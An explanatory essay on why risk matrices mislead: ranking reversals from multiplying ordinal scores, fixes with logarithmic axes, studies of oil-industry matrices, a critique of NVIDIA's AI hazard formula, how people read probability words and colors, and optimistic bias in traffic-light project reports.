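All these results use expected loss as the true measure of risk, whereas Wall would also count the decision maker's preferences. Counting them matters for particular examples, as the fuel leaks show, but it doesn't solve the general problem with matrices. The first lemma requires only a measure of risk that rises smoothly with both likelihood and severity. If a safety manager squares the number of deaths to give large disasters more weight, the curves of equal risk change shape but still slope downward and cross the borders. Some pairs that were in the wrong order are now in the right one, but other pairs are now in the wrong order.

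A different objection is that nobody knows the likelihood and severity exactly. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who described using matrices in crewed spaceflight, argued that both quantities are probability distributions and that multiplying single numbers is wrong. The blog's author agreed in principle, but replied that many projects do define risk as one number times another and that Cox's results apply to them. Uncertainty also affects how much a reversal matters. If an assessor can only place a likelihood somewhere between 0.5% and 15%, a 13-fold error in ranking is harder to excuse than a 2.5-fold error, which is small compared with that range and might well occur in a full calculation too.

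Julian Talbot, who writes about risk and leadership, defends matrices on more practical grounds. Talbot thinks many critics used them badly or in isolation, and that people rarely use a matrix for the analysis itself. They first estimate likelihood and consequence, record both in a register, and perhaps then use the matrix to set priorities. This defense works where the estimates stay next to the color and somebody looks at them. But reversals cause harm at the priority-setting step, so the defense doesn't help a manager who sets priorities by color.

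### How far logarithmic axes help

The most useful repair is to make both axes logarithmic, as the UK register's likelihood bands roughly are. Because

log(p × c) = log p + log c,

the curves of equal risk become straight diagonal lines. A designer can then give all the cells on a diagonal the same color. Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, recommends this for process safety and blames linear axes for much of the overlap between cells. Adding scores does the same job as coloring by diagonals. The International Maritime Organization's matrix, which the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, adds a frequency index to a severity index and treats the sum as the logarithm of the risk. The Def Stan 00-56 table also follows the diagonals exactly, so what looks like a mistake by Cox's theorem is a sensible design if its categories rise in equal multiples. The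 second lemma no longer stands in the way, because it relies on bands that reach down to zero.

For the depot's table, adding the two scores instead of multiplying them removes the reversal at the start of this section. The 24% chance of 8 deaths scores 4 + 1 and the 0.3% chance of 50 deaths scores 2 + 3, so the two risks tie at 5. This is still wrong, but it is a smaller mistake than reversing them. Other reversals remain. A 1.1% chance of 42 deaths scores 6, higher than the 24% chance of 8 deaths, although its expected loss is 0.46 deaths against 1.92.

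The diagonals still cross the cell borders, so no choice of scale can remove the overlap, but logarithmic axes limit it. If every band covers a factor of ten, one cell spans a factor of 100 in risk, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes. Neighboring diagonals then overlap by a factor of ten, and diagonals further apart don't overlap. A reversal can therefore happen only between neighboring diagonals, and the lower-rated risk can be at most ten times the other. If hazards are spread evenly within the cells on the logarithmic scale, 1 in 24 pairs from neighboring diagonals is reversed, or about 4%. An unlucky set of hazards could still produce a wrong answer every time. The factor-of-ten limit doesn't hold for bands with an open end, such as "over 1,000 deaths".

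Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes relieve some of the limitations of linear ones and better separate hazards that differ greatly in size. In *Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors*, Baybutt (2016) counts reversal among the most significant flaws of matrices and treats it as a problem design can address.

One matrix in Baybutt's 2015 slides covers accidents that could kill several people, in tenfold steps, and each cell shows how many factors of ten the company must take off the risk. The ratings have a definite meaning because, at the upper limits of the bands, every cell on the border of "tolerable" represents the same risk, one expected death per 100,000 years. But the matrix can still rate the smaller risk higher. It requires a tenfold reduction for a yearly chance of 2 in 100 million of killing 200 people, yet rates a yearly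 chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing one person as tolerable, although the second risk is 2.5 times the first in expected deaths. When two risks are on neighboring diagonals like this, the matrix can't be trusted to order them, and somebody has to multiply the original estimates of likelihood and deaths for each risk.

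## Why does a score of 12 out of 25 look more exact than it is?

A hazard with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4 scores 12 out of 25 on a matrix that multiplies the two. The score looks like a measurement, but on the UK bands for likelihood and deaths, it can stand for an expected loss of anywhere from 2 to 50 deaths. A score of 12 is also twice a 6 and a little under half the maximum, but the risks can differ by much more. If each step up either axis means five times the likelihood or the harm, the risk at 12 is 25 times the risk at 6, and the risk at 25 is 125 times the risk at 12.

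The scale is also coarser than "out of 25" suggests. Multiplying two whole numbers from 1 to 5 gives only 14 different results, so the scores next to 12 are 10 and 15. The false precision comes from multiplying ranks, which show only the order of the levels.

### When adding works

Suppose a frequent, minor hazard has a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, and a rarer, more serious one has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2. Multiplying these ratings gives scores of 5 and 6. If each step on either scale represents a fivefold increase, the frequent hazard is 25 times as likely and does a fifth of the harm, so its expected loss is five times as large even though its score is lower.

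Adding the ranks gives 6 and 5, which puts the two risks in the right order, because on logarithmic axes the sum of the ranks rises with the size of the risk. Here each extra point in the sum means five times the risk. Multiplying gives scores of 5, 8 and 9 to three risks that are about equal, since each one's ranks add up to 6.

Adding the ranks works only if each step on either axis multiplies the risk by the same factor, but the UK's cost bands rise tenfold and its likelihood bands fivefold. A risk with likelihood 1 and cost 4 therefore adds up to 5, and one with likelihood 5 and cost 1 adds up to 6, although the first risk is 1.6 times as large. A designer could fix this by counting each cost step as 1.43 likelihood steps.

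Neither adding nor multiplying is right when the levels are only words, because nobody knows how big the steps are. Krisper lists several sets of numbers that designers assign to the same five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The choice of numbers can decide which risk comes out ahead:

| Numbers for the five levels | Very high likelihood, very low severity | Medium likelihood, low severity |
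|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Adding puts the left-hand risk ahead in all three rows, but only because of the numbers chosen. The numbers 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 also keep the levels in order, and with them the totals are 11 and 13, which puts the right-hand risk ahead. Krisper points out that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but multiplying 3 by 1 seems natural.

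A five-by-five grid has 300 pairs of different cells. In 200 of them, one cell is at least as high as the other in both likelihood and severity, so the two risks can be ordered without arithmetic. In the other 100, one risk is more likely and the other more severe. Multiplying makes a difference only in those 100 pairs, where the ranks alone are not enough to show which risk is greater.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

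The most detailed study of these problems comes from petroleum engineering. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, first presented in 2013, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched the industry's OnePetro database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They excluded 120 from before 2000. Of the remaining 407, they kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. They then removed papers that repeated the same example, which left 30.

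These papers are a reasonable way to test what the industry's own experts recommend, though they are not a random sample of how oil companies use matrices. In 97% of them, some or all of the categories had no numerical definition. Numerical definitions also differed between papers, with "frequent" meaning more than once a year in one and more than once in ten years in another.

Thomas and colleagues adapted a drilling example from the trade magazine World Oil to show how scores affect a ranking. Fluid is leaking from a section of a well, which could lead to severe fluid losses, trouble controlling the well, or a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas). The matrix has six levels on each axis. In most of the 30 papers, the worst level has the highest number, but in five it has the lowest, so the researchers tried both numbering systems.

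| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranks first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranks second) |
| Well-control trouble | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranks second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranks third) |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranks third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranks first) |

Turning the numbering around moves the blowout from last place to first, although no estimate has changed. The cause is the multiplication. Reversing a six-level scale replaces each rank r with 7 − r, and

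(7 − L)(7 − S) = 49 − 7(L + S) + LS,

which doesn't simply reverse the order of L × S. Sums have no such problem, since reversing both scales turns L + S into 14 − (L + S). In fact, the original World Oil example treated cells on the same diagonal as equal, which amounts to adding. Thomas and colleagues multiplied because they found that more common. Their result is therefore a strong argument against multiplying ranks, but it doesn't show that the original matrix had this flaw.

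The original has a different flaw. It adds the ranks, which counts a step in cost the same as a step in likelihood, even though most of the cost bands grow four- or fivefold from one to the next while the likelihood bands mostly double. The sum puts severe fluid losses first with 9 and the other two level on 8. With the study's typical costs of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, the expected losses are $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, so the blowout should come first by a wide margin.

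### Moving a border by less than one percentage point

Thomas and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depends on where the designer puts the borders between categories. They set the first likelihood border at 1% and made each later border n times the one before. With n = 2 the borders are at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and with n = 3 they are at 1%, 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%. They varied n on one axis at a time, both with the worst level given the highest number and with it given the lowest. The ranking changed with n in three of the four cases, and stayed the same only when they varied the cost axis and gave the worst level the highest number.

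Very small changes were enough. The scores below are for the likelihood axis, with 6 as the worst level:

| n | Severe fluid losses | Well-control trouble | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

From the top row to the second, one border moves from 9.9% to 10.6%. Well-control trouble, which has a 10% chance, now falls below that border and drops from first place to last. In the bottom row, another border has moved from 4.8% to 5.1%, so the blowout, which has a 5% chance, falls below it and is now last.

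The example is somewhat unlucky because two of the three chances lie so close to borders. Severe fluid losses and well-control trouble also have almost the same expected loss, so their order hardly matters. It matters more that the blowout, with twice the expected loss of either, can fall from a tie for first place to last. Adding the ranks reduces the swings but doesn't remove them. The totals go from 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 9 and 10, and then to 10, 9 and 9.

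### The lie factor

The study's third test measures how far scores distort the sizes they stand for. It borrows the "lie factor" from Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, who holds that the size of a graphic should be proportional to the numbers it represents. For two categories on an axis,

lie factor = (relative change in value) ÷ (relative change in score).

In the drilling matrix, the midpoint is $625,000 for cost category 3 and $3 million for category 4. The cost rises by 380% and the score by 33%, so the lie factor, which is the ratio of the two increases, is 11.4. It would be 1 if scores and values grew in proportion.

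Thomas and colleagues averaged this over the categories of each matrix and gave figures for nine papers. On the cost or consequence axis the averages were 1, 5, 16, 28, 30, 85, 94, 96 and 745. Five papers also had a figure for probability: 3, 113, 245, 389 and 5,935. The top consequence category had no upper limit in any of the matrices, which would make the lie factor infinite, so the researchers left that category out and their figures are too low. (Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a report on Bratvold's conference talk, says that the team analyzed some 1,300 papers, but the published study has lie factors for only nine.)

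A high lie factor doesn't by itself mean that a scale is bad. On a five-level scale, the fivefold steps that suit the UK register have lie factors of 4, 8, 12 and 16, an average of 10. Earthquake magnitudes would also have high lie factors. The researchers recognize that the principle is hard to apply to exponential data, but object that matrices distort different parts of the same scale by different amounts. That objection is fair for the drilling matrix, which has uneven steps. For an evenly stepped logarithmic scale, a high lie factor is mainly a warning not to treat the scores as amounts, as people do when they multiply them.

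### How easy detection can hide a severe hazard

Engineers often multiply three ranks instead of two. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part of a product could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ranks gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

Suppose a carmaker rates a brake failure 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 1 for detection, because inspectors are almost certain to find the fault. Its risk priority number, the product of the three ratings, is 30. A dashboard rattle rated 2, 6 and 5 gets 60, so a team working down the list would deal with the rattle first. Krisper objects that easy detection can greatly reduce the number without reducing the hazard.

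Whether that is a mistake depends on when somebody detects the fault. If inspectors catch 99% of faulty brakes before the cars leave the factory, they prevent 99% of the accidents, and a lower priority makes sense. A warning light that comes on as the brakes fail also makes the fault easy to detect, but it helps the driver much less. The single number doesn't show which kind of detection the team meant, or that the failure could kill someone.

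The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds its ranks instead. According to Krisper, it rates severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, all on roughly logarithmic scales. A total of 7 gives a safety level of A, and a total of 10 gives the strictest level, D. A hazard with the highest severity and exposure still gets a B when drivers can easily control it, so one good rating doesn't cancel out the other two. Ratings near the border between two ranks are still ambiguous. A situation that arises six times a year could count as "a few times a year" or as "once a month or more often". A one-rank difference can change the safety level, and Krisper says a drop from D to C halves the development work.

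### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The hazard score from 1 to 64 quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 survey, is NVIDIA's. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's framework, which has applied since August 2025. As of December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, showed no later update. According to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), NVIDIA and Microsoft also published a taxonomy in October 2026 of risks for businesses that use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

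NVIDIA's formula is

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency is scored from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four factors are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2, with 2 for harms that are permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot often misspells people's names. The probability is high (4), and the problem is intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and random (2). The score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 30. Now suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and assessors give this a very low probability (1) and the worst possible value for everything else. The score is 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. The misspelled names score almost twice as high as the weapon because the formula treats severity as duration plus speed of onset and has no term for how many people a hazard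 would harm.

The framework's sample entry gives disinformation a score of 49, which falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. No combination of the listed values gives 49; the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The figure is probably a placeholder or a mistake, but it looks as exact as any other. As with the brake inspection, making a hidden hazard easy to detect can cut the score, here from 64 to 40, even if most people who read the false story never check for a watermark.

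This formula is weakest at comparing risks across models. Simkin and colleagues write that such comparisons are far more useful than the exact size of each risk, which offers little insight. NVIDIA's other rating, the MR1 to MR5 level that determines who must approve a model, is better for comparison. Engineers rate the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5, and the highest of the three becomes the level. This method requires only that a 4 on one scale be about as serious as a 4 on another, and a low rating for autonomy can't cancel a high one for capabilities.

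### Are the scores only labels?

Multiplied scores have to put risks in the right order, even if they are only labels for sorting and nobody mistakes a 12 for a quantity. The scores of 5 for the frequent hazard and 6 for the rarer one put those two in the wrong order. Using scores as sorting labels is easier to defend when they only separate the obviously serious risks from the obviously trivial ones.

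People use the scores for more than sorting. The English hospitals cut them into colored bands, some graders of AI companies average their ranks, and NVIDIA's template compares a score before and after safeguards. Such comparisons can badly misstate what a safeguard achieves. If each step on the likelihood scale is five times as likely as the one below, moving down one step always removes 80% of the risk. But for a hazard with a severity of 4, that step can lower the score from 20 to 16, an apparent cut of 20%, or from 8 to 4, an apparent cut of 50%.

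Oil IT Journal reports that practitioners at Bratvold's talk defended matrices as good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold replied that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation". The practitioners have a point about the grid, which shows a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster in different corners. But multiplying likelihood by consequence can give both a score of 5. Even Talbot, who defends matrices, thinks this multiplication "sets them up to fail". The US military's hazard codes use a number for severity and a letter for probability, so the two can't be multiplied.

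## How do people read the words and colors?

A reader who knows the bands behind a matrix can work out which risks a cell allows, but many readers see only a color or a word such as "unlikely" and have to guess what it covers. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such words for decades, so the evidence about words is much better than the evidence about grids and colors.

### What "serious possibility" meant to the people who wrote it

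In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

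The board had agreed on a phrase without noticing that its members disagreed about the risk. This is one man's recollection of a few conversations, but it fits a survey from the same period. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that respondents generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about other expressions.

Kent's remedy was a table that matched phrases to odds. Kent dropped the first version, which had 11 phrases, because it drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second had five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision, and the table never became a standard part of the estimates. Other organizations later adopted similar tables, which let researchers compare how readers interpreted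 a phrase with its official definition.

### The climate panel's four phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested these phrases on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

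The volunteers were in four groups. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button at any time to see the panel's table of definitions. A third saw the official range printed beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one. The table below combines the first two groups into one, since neither had a range in the sentence, and the last two into another.

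| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same number. Readers' estimates tended to be too close to 50%, so they took strong statements for weaker ones. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

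Letting people open the table of definitions made little difference. The whole range people gave fitted the official meaning in 6% of answers from those who never saw the table and 13.5% from those who could open it. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put some phrases in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. Readers also allowed a wider spread when the printed range was wider. For "very likely", the spread was 23 points when they saw the official range and 11 when they saw the narrower one.

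Some of the errors may come from how the sentences were worded. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained "not", such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have given a high number. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase, so double negatives probably don't explain much of the result.

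A much larger survey, summarized in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), had the same result. It collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages from 24 countries, and in every sample people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase raised the share of readings that fit the definition from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". It also reduced the differences between languages. In *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, the Chinese readings were much further from the official meanings.

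Even with "greater than 90%" printed in the sentence, more than 60% of people gave an answer that didn't fit it. They can't all have been unaware of the definition. Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the authors' meaning. "Very likely" also covers only a tenth of the scale, compared with a third for "likely", so a careless answer is more likely to miss it, and nearly every miss falls on the side toward 50%. Some misses were slight. In the Illinois study, half the people who saw a range put "very likely" at 90% or higher.

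### Changing the definitions instead

If readers won't adopt the official meanings, an organization could redefine its phrases to match how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, took the numbers that Americans in the international survey gave for the four phrases and used two statistical methods to find the borders that best separated the phrases. They then checked the new definitions against British and Australian answers. Between 41% and 50% of those answers fitted the new definitions, compared with only 25–27% for the official ones, even though the participants had the official table in front of them.

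Part of this gain comes from wider bands. Under the new definitions, "very likely" starts at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, and "very unlikely" runs from 0 to 15%. A 0 to 15% band would be nearly useless in the UK's risk register, because it would cover three of the register's five likelihood bands and half of a fourth. Definitions based on ordinary usage are easier to understand, but they put rare disasters with very different probabilities under the same label. Printing the number is more useful for an organization that deals with rare events.

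Official lists defining probability phrases also differ. Ho and colleagues found that the lists US and British defense intelligence used at the time differed on every phrase. An American analyst could call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst following the list could use that word only for 15–20%. A reader who had learned one list would misread reports written with the other.

### Two phrases for the same number

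Two phrases can suggest nearly the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 UK residents read climate forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took the first to mean 24% and the second 19%.

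The participants then completed a sentence about a possible flood by choosing a reason. Of those who saw "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would *not* happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". When a scientist in a discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others present, compared with 22% when the scientist said "a small possibility". When participants used a graph of model results to pick a sea-level rise that matched their phrase, 60% of the "unlikely" group chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% of the "small possibility" group.

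It is less clear that the wording changes what people do. In another of the experiments, with 802 people, the wording made no difference to how concerned they felt. But Juanchich and colleagues cite a study of a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

It is still safer to avoid "unlikely" on its own in a risk register, which is meant to make people prepare for events that probably won't happen. A number works well. In the experiment with 802 people, "10–33%" drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did.

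### Do people see five equal steps?

Matrices and rating scales usually number their levels 1 to 5, even when each level stands for several times as much risk as the one below. European avalanche services use such a scale, with a color and a name for each level from "low" to "very high", and explain in their guidance that the danger rises exponentially.

Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people who use the Scottish avalanche forecasts what the levels meant to them. Most had more than five winters of experience, and many had more than twenty. For each level, 320 of them estimated how likely a person crossing a large, steep slope would be to set off an avalanche. The average answers rose in a nearly straight line: 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%. A risk that doubled at each level might go 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%,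 80%. Only 11% of respondents gave answers in which every step was larger than the one before.

Like the public, the professional forecasters who issue the warnings tended to overestimate the chance of an avalanche and to underestimate how sharply that chance rises from one level to the next. Evidently, people can have long experience with a scale and still not read it as its designers intended.

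The survey may exaggerate the problem, though. Respondents saw the five levels in order and rated each on a slider from 0 to 100, which encourages evenly spaced answers. The danger level also depends on how widespread the weak spots are and how large the avalanches would be, so a forecaster could believe that danger rises exponentially without believing that the chance of setting one off also does. However, the Swiss avalanche service states that this chance does increase sharply from level to level.

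### A grid or a paragraph?

The main experiments on matrices themselves come from the University of Cambridge. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online studies with 2,699 people in the UK. The studies used the likelihood bands of the National Risk Register and five levels of impact, from "limited" to "catastrophic".

In the first study, 1,426 people read about two hypothetical flood risks, A and B. Some saw a standard matrix with rectangular cells, some saw one with square cells, and some saw one whose cells grew larger toward the top right. The rest read a short paragraph with the same information. Everyone then answered eight simple questions, such as how likely risk A was, and 18 harder ones that required them to compare risks on the uneven scales.

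People could read the standard matrix well enough, averaging 6.8 correct answers out of 8 on the simple questions, but they averaged only 7.60 out of 18 on the comparisons. People who read the paragraph instead averaged 7.21 on the comparisons, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who used the matrix with growing cells averaged 7.75. Their lead over the paragraph group was statistically significant, but it was only about half a question.

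The comparisons were hard because a step on the scale doesn't always mean the same amount. Suppose a flood barrier moves risk A from likelihood level 4 (5% to 25%) to level 3, and a new drain moves risk B from level 2 (0.2% to 1%) to level 1. The typical reduction for A is about 25 times as large, but the two improvements look equal because each risk moved one step.

In the second study, Sutherland and colleagues tested a simple remedy on 1,273 new participants. Half saw levels labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read that each level was five times the one below, so the new labels were only a reminder. The average score was 7.61 out of 18 with the original labels and 10.39 with the new ones, by far the largest effect in either study.

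The researchers also varied where they put the explanation of the levels. It appeared either in a separate key or directly on the axes (for the paragraph, within the sentences). These are the average scores out of 18:

| Format | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, explained on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
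| Growing cells, explained on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Paragraph, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Paragraph, explained in the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

The better labels raised the score in every row, including the paragraphs. A paragraph with good labels and a separate key scored higher than every matrix labeled 1 to 5 and about as high as the best matrices. How the levels were numbered affected scores much more than whether people saw a grid.

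One set of questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which a reader could work out directly from the new labels 125 and 25. When the researchers left those questions out, the labels still had most of their effect. But people who saw the labels did slightly worse on the simplest questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. Even with the labels, the average person got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

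Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledge that a label such as 625 could make a rough judgment look more exact than it is. But the new labels remove the worst consequence of multiplying scores, which is that a hazard at levels 5 and 1 ranks below one at levels 3 and 2. The new labels for these hazards are 625 and 125, which are in the right order and, on fivefold scales, in the right ratio.

The British government used the growing cells in its 2020 register, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre. Neither study found a significant difference between growing cells and a standard matrix. The evidence for the labels is stronger, since they made a clear difference, but the 2026 register still scores its likelihood bands from 1 to 5.

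These results don't show that a paragraph can replace a real register. Participants considered only one or two risks at a time, and a paragraph describing all 73 entries on the 2026 matrix would be very hard to use. A grid probably has a greater advantage when readers have to find and compare many risks. Even in the second study, participants scored somewhat higher with matrices than with paragraphs when the researchers included the simple questions (about 14 out of 24, against 12.9).

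We also don't know how far the results apply to people who work with matrices. The participants came from a market research panel, and the floods were imaginary. The 359 people in the second study who had used risk matrices before did comparatively well with the standard design, probably because they were used to it. Sutherland and colleagues therefore suggest training experienced users before giving them a new format. The avalanche forecasters' answers suggest that familiarity alone may not solve the problem, but nobody asked them to use a grid.

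### Paying to cross a color border

Color can also mislead readers, because it changes between some neighboring cells and not others. On the five-by-five table for the fuel depot, one hazard might have a 50% chance of killing 500 people. Cutting that chance to 10% prevents 200 expected deaths, but the hazard only moves from one red cell to another. Cutting the likelihood of another hazard with the same death toll from 10% to 2% prevents 40 expected deaths and moves it from a red cell to a yellow one. If both projects cost the same, the first prevents five times as many expected deaths for the money, but the second looks better on the matrix.

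In *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*, Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2023) expected people to simplify the grid to its broad categories and so overvalue moving a risk from one color to another. They tested this in two randomized studies, measuring which risk reductions people chose and how much people would pay for them. They used both the usual design, with one color per cell, and an alternative in which a cell could be split between two colors.

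The results gave some evidence that people were tempted to pick risk reductions that crossed a color border, even when those reductions had no advantage. The effect was stronger among people who were good with numbers, and may have been limited to them. This is surprising, since one might expect them to look past the colors. Less numerate participants may have answered more erratically, which would make any consistent preference harder to detect.

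The evidence on color is weaker than the evidence on axis labels. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post on quality management, quotes the researchers' conclusion, which calls the findings preliminary. The effect did not appear consistently when they looked separately at risks with different levels of impact, and they made their recommendation "pending future research" that replicates the effect.

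The Winton Centre leaflet goes beyond the experiments. It describes highly numerate people as the ones most likely to use risk matrices, which implies that professionals are especially at risk. That may be true, but the researchers' conclusion singles out numerate users *without* training in matrices, and many professionals have had such training. An experiment with safety managers choosing between real projects would be a much better test.

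The finding also concerns the borders between colors and offers little evidence that red has a special effect. Research on red is inconsistent. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, examined studies in which people briefly saw red before a test. Of the 50 results in the main group, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed. If the explanation about broad categories is right, blue and gray would tempt people to cross a border just as much, so choosing calmer colors would not solve the problem.

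The researchers cautiously suggest leaving color out of a matrix when the aim is to inform people without bias. They say color may be useful when the aim is to get people to act, for instance when an organization has decided to reduce every risk above a certain level. In that case, the designer partly wants people to prefer risk reductions that cross a color border.

Under such a rule, the preference may be reasonable for a manager. The participants in the experiments gained nothing from a change of color, but managers can. In the US military's system, for example, red hazards need a senior official's approval, so a manager saves time and trouble by turning one yellow, even if spending the same money on another red hazard would prevent five times as many deaths.

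## Why do traffic-light reports stay green on projects in trouble?

A manager who is rewarded when a risk moves from red to yellow can get the reward by changing the rating without reducing the risk. This is especially easy in a traffic-light report, a status report that marks each project or item red, amber or green, because the person who chooses the color is often responsible for the work.

Typically, each team leader picks a color for one piece of work every week or month. The project manager combines these into one color for the project, and a program manager or project office does the same for a group of projects. Executives may see only a page of colors with a line of comment beside each. Green usually means that a project should deliver what it promised on time and within budget. Amber means that it has problems its manager expects to solve, and red means that it will probably fail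 without help from senior managers.

A project in trouble can keep its green rating because nobody has defined the colors clearly, someone softens the bad news, or the rule for combining many ratings into one hides the red ones.

### Two honest people, two colors

In PMI's *How do you know the status of your project?*, a project manager recalls reporting a politically important project as green just before going on vacation. No major new problem came up that week, but when the manager returned, the director who oversaw the project was reporting it to senior management as red.

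Two people may sincerely give the same project different colors because they are rating different things. A project that has met every deadline but has its hardest work ahead is green if the color describes progress to date, and could be red if it describes the chance of finishing on time. A company can reduce such disagreements by defining the colors in numbers. For example, green could mean a forecast finish within two weeks of the plan, amber up to six weeks late, and red anything later. Any remaining disagreement would be about the forecast date, which is easier to check than a color.

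Even with clear definitions, the forecast can be wrong. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) distinguishes error, a manager's honest mistakes about a project's status, from bias, the habit of reporting a better status than the manager believes. In its probability model, error and bias together can make the reported status very different from the true one, and the size of the difference depends heavily on bias. Numerical definitions do little to prevent bias, because a manager can report an overly optimistic forecast date instead of an overly optimistic color.

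### How often do managers soften bad news?

The best-known figures come from a survey of project managers by Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the research for executives. According to that summary, 56 experienced managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of reports were deliberately rosier than the manager's own view.

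These figures are rough because they depend on what 56 people told researchers about biasing reports, which people may be reluctant to admit. They also don't show how often the bias changed a project's color. If amber covers delays of two to six weeks, a manager who reports a five-week delay as three weeks has biased the report without changing the color.

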